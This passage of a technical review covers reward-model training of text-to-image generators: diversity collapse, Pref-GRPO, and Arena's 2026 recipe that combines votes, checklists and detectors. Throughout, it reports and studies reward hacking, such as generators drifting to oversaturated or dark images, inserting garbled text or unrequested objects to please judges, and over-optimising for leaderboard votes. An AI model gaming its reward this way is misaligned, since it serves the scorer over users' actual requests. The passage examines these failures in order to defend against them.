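- **Layouts:** A detector marks the objects in several pictures for the same prompt. The score is higher when their positions overlap less.
- **Tones:** The score adds up the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

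Apart from layout, these mostly test whether images vary in ways the prompts ask for. A model that draws similar faces for an elderly South Asian woman and a young white man is ignoring instructions as well as lacking variety. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2.1 as the training reward.

| Training | Face similarity | Styles | Layouts | Tones | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
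| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

The two models with the highest rewards lost the most variety. They produced nearly identical faces and the same glossy, often overexposed look, even for prompts that asked for dark or black-and-white pictures. Adding CLIP score to the reward raised the variety of faces to about its original level or above, but styles, layouts and tones remained less varied than before training.

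D²-Align, the team's remedy, corrects the reward before it trains the generator. HPSv2.1 compares a picture's vector with the prompt's vector e. D²-Align keeps the generator frozen and learns one vector b, which it uses to shift every prompt:

ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ is e + b and e₋ is e − b, both rescaled to length 1. Without the rescaling, ẽ would be e + 2b. The program chooses b to give the frozen generator's own pictures the highest possible score, then freezes b and trains the generator on the corrected reward.

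Chen and colleagues say that this removes the reward model's bias. But learning b involves no new human judgements, so the correction can't identify which of the reward model's preferences are mistaken. It probably works because the original pictures already score well under the corrected reward, so the generator gains less by moving away from them.

The last row of the table is the cleanest test because it changes only DanceGRPO's reward. Variety improved on all four measures, but the gain in HPSv2.1 shrank from 0.051 to 0.009. Some variety may have survived because the model changed less. A comparison with an ordinary DanceGRPO run stopped at the same HPSv2.1 score would show how much the correction itself contributes.

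Twenty evaluators compared pictures from five models on 100 prompts and chose D²-Align's as the best 48.2% of the time, where chance would give 20%. In a separate test of variety in tone, evaluators chose D²-Align 33.7% of the time, the original FLUX 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

### When four pictures are almost equally good

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trace some reward hacking to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can turn small differences between scores into large differences in advantage. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

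Small errors in the reward then have large effects. If the reward model overrates the second picture by 0.03, perhaps because it scores dark images too highly, that picture's advantage jumps from −0.45 to 1.18. In the widely spaced group, the same error would change it only from −0.45 to −0.35. Wang and colleagues call this effect "illusory advantage". When the pictures in a group are nearly equal, a slight bias can decide which one scores highest, and training then reinforces that picture as strongly as if it were clearly better.

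Their experiments fit this account. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the pictures became badly oversaturated around step 160 while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward, a vision-language reward model, made the pictures unnaturally dark, but more gradually. HPSv2's scores lie closer together within a group, which would explain why the pictures degraded sooner with it, but the two reward models also differ in many other ways.

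### Win rates from pairwise judgements

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, looks at two pictures from the group at a time and chooses the better one. In a group of G pictures, each picture's reward is its win rate:

w = number of wins / (G − 1)

Wang and colleagues argue that this solves the problem because win rates are spread between 0 and 1. But near ties still produce full-sized advantages, because Pref-GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If the judge consistently ranks four nearly tied pictures, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

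Win rates limit how much a picture can gain from an extreme score. If three pictures score 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 and a fourth scores 0.90, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73 when computed from scores and 1.34 when computed from win rates. A judge that sees two pictures together may also rank them more reliably than one that scores them separately.

The team separated these effects by turning UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts.

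| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 62.9% | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8% | 59.3% | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP score | 61.8% | 64.9% | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6% | 67.3% | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3% | 68.1% | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5% | 70.5% | 1.44 |

Computing win rates from the old scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, which supports the idea that the size of the scores was part of the problem. But this added less than one point on UniGenBench, and nearly all of Pref-GRPO's lead there came from the new judge. The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the UniGenBench pictures. In a separate check, its judgements matched those of the majority of five people in 83% of 400 cases.

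Comparing pictures in pairs takes longer than scoring each one. Eight pictures need 8 scores but 28 comparisons, and 16 pictures need 16 scores but 120 comparisons. In the team's timing test, switching from scores to comparisons increased the time needed to compute the rewards for one training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

These counts allow one comparison per pair, so the order of the pictures can bias the result. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a judge that saw each pair in only one order chose the first picture in 62.5% of 716,800 comparisons. Training with that judge finished 3.84 points behind training with a judge that saw both orders. The study describes this gap as consistent with harm from the bias but doesn't claim to have proved the cause. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judgements at random,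 Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9%. However, a steady preference for the first picture doesn't cancel out as random mistakes partly do.

### Three causes and their defences

Some of these failures come from errors in the reward model. LLaVA misread the turtles, and HPSv2 misses malformed objects. The remedy is a more accurate reward, through a detector such as ArtifactReward, a better pairwise judge, or training data that includes the faults. Averaging several rewards helps only when they have different weaknesses. D²-Align also targets reward errors. The collapse it addresses is at least partly such an error, since a bright picture is wrong when the user asked for a dark one.

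A generator can also lose variety when the reward model is right about average taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer style A to style B, and the original generator makes each half the time. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β) = 1.5^10, or about 58, and makes style B less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer it. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the scores already match people's preferences.

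Reward models can learn a taste that raters really have. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), individual raters favoured attractive faces, and so did reward models trained on such choices. Many of those models started from CLIP, and comparison with CLIP itself suggests that the bias came from the preference training. *Position* (2025) objects to optimising for an "imaginary average" and reports that reward models give lower scores to pictures that faithfully follow prompts for unconventional styles. Those lower scores are partly ordinary errors too, because someone who asks for an ugly picture wants one. The image company Krea, as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), says that broad preference data helps with anatomy or text, where there is a right answer, but is a poor guide to aesthetics.

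One defence is to reward variety directly. DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), removes pictures with outlying rewards from training, varies the wording of the prompts, and rewards differences within each group. The paper reports 4% to 81% more diversity than other methods at the same level of alignment. Another defence is to learn individual tastes. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collects 70,000 personal ratings and trains a reward model that adapts to each user. Ratings remain difficult to predict when users strongly disagree, which is when personalisation matters most.

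Training can also push a generator far from the pictures that people labelled, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The KL penalty and early stopping limit this drift and can preserve some variety, but they don't make the reward model more accurate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping ends training before the collapse but leaves its cause in place. Collecting new human labels for the current generator's pictures, as in HERO, addresses the problem more directly.

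A fixed KL penalty also holds back useful changes. *GARDO* (2025) therefore applies the penalty to only some of the pictures and resets the reference model during training. It also adds auxiliary reward models and adjusts the advantages to favour pictures that differ from the rest of their group, so it defends against all three causes.

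## Arena's 2026 training run: five million votes combined with checklists

Arena is a company that ranks AI models by the votes of its website's users. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) describes how its researchers used those votes to train two strong image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They combined a reward model with checklists and hack detectors, then let the website's users judge the result.

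### From votes to a reward model

A visitor types a prompt and sees pictures from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one, and the site then reveals the models' names, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. Voters therefore can't simply favour a company they like. As in Pick-a-Pic, they judge pictures they asked for themselves. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score s for each generator, on a scale where

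P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Some votes are nearly useless because the prompt doesn't ask for a picture. Users have asked the image generators for a résumé or a video, or for changes to a photo they never uploaded. Arena built a language-model filter to remove such prompts, which were about 15% of the total. The best generators' scores then rose and the weaker ones' fell, as one would expect if the removed votes were close to random.

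Ban and colleagues removed low-quality prompts and careless voters from the reward model's training data, leaving about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. The public leaderboard from Arena (2026) included 5.4 million votes by 5 June, so the reward model probably learned from most of those votes.

The reward model is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, with one added layer that outputs a score. Arena trained it in a single pass over the votes, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss. During training, Arena made small random changes to each picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and added a little noise. Some earlier reward models reward a particular tint, and these changes should make this model less likely to do so.

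### When preference was the only reward

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a flow-matching model with 32 billion parameters, using DiffusionNFT's update. They used 10,000 prompts from Arena's users, after a strict filter removed those that were vague, very short or not in English. In each round the model made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts.

Arena measured progress by having Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, compare the trained model's pictures with the original model's on 1,000 other prompts. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts differed, the result counted as half a win. The judging instructions came from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which tests reward models on comparisons that experts had judged.

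When preference was the only reward, the score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. With Arena's reward model, the best checkpoint won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, which is no real improvement. With PickScore, the best checkpoint won 46.1%. Both trained models followed prompts less well than the original and got steadily worse at it, although the one trained with Arena's reward model maintained its visual quality. The decline was greater on Ideogram-4, where the win rates were 26.6% with Arena's reward model and 33.4% with PickScore.

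Five million votes and a much larger network therefore didn't remove PickScore's old tendency to favour beauty over the prompt.

### A checklist of what the prompt asks for

The first added reward measures whether the picture contains what the user requested. The method comes from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Arena paper. Before training, the language model Gemini 3 Pro breaks each of the 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt and 182,230 in total. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the prompt's questions about each picture, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

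Some questions depend on others. One prompt, for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, has 16 questions. Three of them ask whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny, and whether they are part of the mandala. If the judge finds no skulls, the program marks the other two "no" without asking the judge. A picture with no skulls that gets everything else right scores 13/16, or about 0.81.

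This rule stops a picture from earning credit for the details of an object that isn't there. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the rule. The version trained without it won 45.8% of comparisons against the version trained with it.

They also checked an older version of the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, against a human annotator on 1,810 questions, and it gave the right answer 91.9% of the time. Nobody has audited the 182,230 training questions themselves, which the October paper lists as a limitation.

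*Arena-T2I Hard* is also a benchmark of 310 long prompts, which average about 430 words and 30 checklist questions each. The best of 11 commercial generators satisfied 85.5% of the questions and the worst 52.3%. Recraft V4 came fourth on the checklist but ranked only 29th on Arena's leaderboard, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came second to last on the checklist but ranked 15th on the leaderboard. In the paper's table, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.65 across the 11 generators. This suggests that leaderboard rank partly predicts faithfulness to the prompt, although Ban and colleagues conclude that a high rank fails to predict it. The relationship is loose enough for a generator to win more votes while becoming less faithful, or the reverse.

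The checklist can't replace the preference score. After training on the checklist alone, FLUX.2-dev won only 36.6% of comparisons with the original model, and its pictures lost detail, scenery and requested styles.

### A checklist of what the prompt doesn't ask for

A generator can also satisfy the first checklist by adding something the prompt rules out. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and the first checklist added a solid wooden horse on the table, which makes it easier for a judge to answer "yes" to a question about toys.

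The second checklist therefore covers unwanted content, with questions about explicit bans, the background, the requested style, and any prominent object that the prompt didn't mention. Extra detail is often welcome, though, because a prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves nearly everything open. A prompt like "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" leaves less room for additions because it specifies the viewpoint, style and background.

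Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 3,140 of the training prompts strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and the second checklist counts only for the strict prompts. Two authors labelled 400 other prompts without seeing the model's labels. For 89.5% of these, they agreed with the model on whether the prompt was strict.

### Detectors and the veto

After training with these rewards, the team reviewed 205 of the new model's failures and found two recurring reward hacks. The model added garbled writing where the prompt hadn't asked for text, such as on a napkin. It also tended to produce cinematic photographs, even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator.

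Each hack got its own detector, again with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The detector for garbled text checks one picture at a time, since the flaw is visible in a single picture. Too much photorealism is harder to judge from one picture, so the second detector compares the picture with one the untrained model made for the same prompt. It runs only when the prompt specifies a style other than photography.

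Like DanceGRPO, the program normalises each reward separately before adding them up, here with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the current batch:

z = (r − μ) / σ

A preference score of 1.5 now means one and a half standard deviations above average. The total is

R = z_pref + z_requested + g · z_unwanted

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. All three rewards have equal weight, and the team didn't tune the weights.

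If a detector fires, it changes only the preference score:

- A positive score becomes 0, so 1.5 becomes 0.
- A score of zero or below stays as it is, so −0.5 stays −0.5.

Suppose a picture for a strict prompt scores 1.5 on preference, 0.2 on requested content and 0.3 on unwanted additions. Its total is 2.0, or 0.5 if it contains garbled text. DiffusionNFT then converts each total to a number between 0 and 1. Here the scale is linear, with 0 at five standard deviations below the prompt's average and 1 at five above. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the clean picture gets 0.7 and the garbled one gets 0.55, which is close to the 0.5 that leaves the model unchanged.

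The detectors act only as a veto, so a picture that passes keeps its preference score and gets no bonus. If passing earned a bonus, the generator could increase its reward by removing all writing, including text the user wanted, or by making pictures that fool the detectors.

The detectors still affect the comparison within a group. If two pictures both have a preference score of 1.5 and one contains garbled text, the clean one ends up ahead because it keeps its score. A detector can at most cancel the preference reward for a hack.

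Ban and colleagues trained one model without the detectors and one with them, then averaged their LoRA updates. The two models tended to fail on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original model on 204 of the 1,000 test prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 of those prompts were the same.

### What each part contributed

The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. The team ran everything once with Arena's reward model and once with PickScore.

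| Rewards | Gemini, Arena's model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena's model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Also unwanted additions | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Also hack detectors | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

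Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and comes from a single training run. The team also used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of five saved versions, which makes the figures slightly too high. On 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the averaged model won 60.1%.

The first checklist helped in all four columns. The second clearly helped in only two, Arena's reward model as judged by Gemini and PickScore as judged by GPT-5.4. The detectors didn't raise the overall win rate, although the model trained with them won more often because of clean text. Their main benefit seems to come from the averaging.

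The table is also weak evidence that five million votes make a better reward. The models trained with Arena's reward model did better when Gemini was the judge, but those trained with PickScore, which was trained on about half a million choices made in 2023, did better when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The team's test of data size used only Gemini. The win rate rose from 53.7% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000, which was most of the gain, and then to 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all 5.6 million.

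A small public version of the recipe, using 1,000 prompts and PickScore, reached 61.5% with Gemini and 60.4% with GPT-5.4, close to the result with ten times as many prompts.

Further experiments tested how the rewards were combined. These win rates are Gemini's.

| Change | Arena's model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted-additions checklist: all prompts → strict prompts only | 60.5% → 64.2% | 52.0% → 58.1% |
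| Detectors: all prompts → relevant prompts only | 55.9% → 63.5% | 57.0% → 57.1% |
| Detectors: bonus for passing → veto | 52.6% → 63.5% | 41.9% → 57.1% |
| Averaging: two versions from one run → two different runs | 64.4% → 66.0% | 56.1% → 62.6% |

The veto made the largest difference, and GPT-5.4's evaluation gave the same result. Models trained with a bonus for passing the detectors did worse than models trained without detectors. This fits the argument that a detector is a poor training target.

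### Results on the leaderboard

Ban and colleagues then entered the trained models on Arena's leaderboard, where users compared them blind with the other generators.

| Model | Arena score |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, original | 1132.8 ± 14 |
| FLUX.2-dev, trained | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4, original | 1204 ± 4 |
| Ideogram-4, trained | 1224 ± 13 |

FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points, so by the formula above, the trained model should beat the original about 60% of the time. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain has a margin of error of about 19 points, which puts the win rate between 57% and 62%. These rates only estimate the result of a direct comparison, because they come from votes against the whole field of generators. They fall within the range that the two AI judges gave.

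Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, for an expected win rate of 53%. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. The training recipe differed a little. Training damaged the model's ability to write text in pictures, so the team added a reward for correct text. They saw no clear reward hacking and used no detectors or averaging.

The gain for FLUX.2-dev depends partly on the baseline, which in this test was the team's own copy of the original model. The June leaderboard lists a Black Forest Labs model under a non-commercial licence, probably the public version of FLUX.2-dev, at 1150 ± 5. The gain over that score would be 52 points, or a 57% win rate.

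The trained Ideogram-4 scored higher than every open model on the leaderboard of 4 September. It was still far below OpenAI's best model, which had a score of 1385 ± 6 in June. With that gap, the trained Ideogram-4 would win about 28% of the time against OpenAI's model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the arrival of Qwen-Image-2.1 on 22 September, and by 29 November it was the best open model on Arena's leaderboard for art prompts.

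### The same public as teacher and judge

Votes by real users are stronger evidence than the automatic scores in most papers on this subject, because the voters wrote their own prompts and didn't know which picture came from the trained model.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for Arena, and the experiment relied only on Arena's users, who wrote the training prompts, provided the feedback that trained the reward model and judged the outcome. The result shows that a generator can learn to please these users, but not that designers, children's publishers or another website's users would like the new pictures better.

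Voters elsewhere seem to have different preferences from Arena's. On the Artificial Analysis *Text to Image Leaderboard*, the original Ideogram-4 scores 1011 and the original FLUX.2-dev 1000, a gap of 11 points. On Arena, the gap was 71 points with the team's copy of FLUX.2-dev. Entering the trained models on a second leaderboard would show how much of the gain carries over to other voters.

Arena has dealt with a related problem before. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its language model Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference. Arena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Ban and colleagues are open about what they did, but if developers train on a leaderboard's own votes, a higher score on it becomes weaker evidence that a generator is better in general.

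### Other checklist rewards

Several other teams trained image generators with checklists in 2026. *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to score each criterion on a prompt's list as 1 or 0. *WeLM-Image* (November 2026) uses a checklist for matching the prompt and separate rewards for beauty, text and naturalness. A language model writes each list before seeing any picture, so every picture for a prompt is judged by the same standard. WeLM-Image's text reward also penalises any visible writing when the prompt isn't suited to text, a fault that Arena handles with a veto.

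Another approach is to use one short list for all prompts. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns a small set of weighted rules from human choices, using a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. Such a list is easy to inspect, but it can't cover details specific to one prompt, such as the skulls in a particular mandala. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, a fixed list of 15 general questions written by Ban and colleagues did 3.4 points worse than separate questions for each prompt.

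Replacing PickScore with a checklist about beauty made the results 1.7 points worse and took about ten times as much computation. Adding more preference models didn't help either. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on four of them won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original. In 1,899 human votes, people preferred the model trained on PickScore and the content checklist to six alternatives 64.1% of the time overall, and to the original 55.9% of the time. Votes seem to be the better source of feedback on beauty, and checklists the better source on content.

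*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines votes and checklists in one reward model. For each prompt, the model writes a list of qualities with weights that add up to 1, then scores two pictures from 0 to 4 on each quality. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a picture with scores of 4, 2 and 3 gets a weighted total of 3.2 and beats one with scores of 2, 4 and 4, which gets 3.0. The model can give most of the weight to physical plausibility when the prompt asks for a realistic photograph, and favour originality when the prompt is for a fantasy picture.

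To train it, Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro about 32,000 pairs with the human choice marked, and had Gemini write a checklist and scores that led to that choice. The table shows how often several judges agreed with the experts in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*.

| Judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% |
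| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% |

The choices of GPT-5.4, one of the two judges in Arena's experiments, differ from the experts' on nearly a third of these pairs, which is another reason to be cautious about differences of a few points between Arena's versions.

RubricRM's main results measure how well it judges pictures, but a better judge doesn't always make a better training reward. Like Pref-GRPO's judge, it compares pictures two at a time, which would be slow with Arena's groups of 24.
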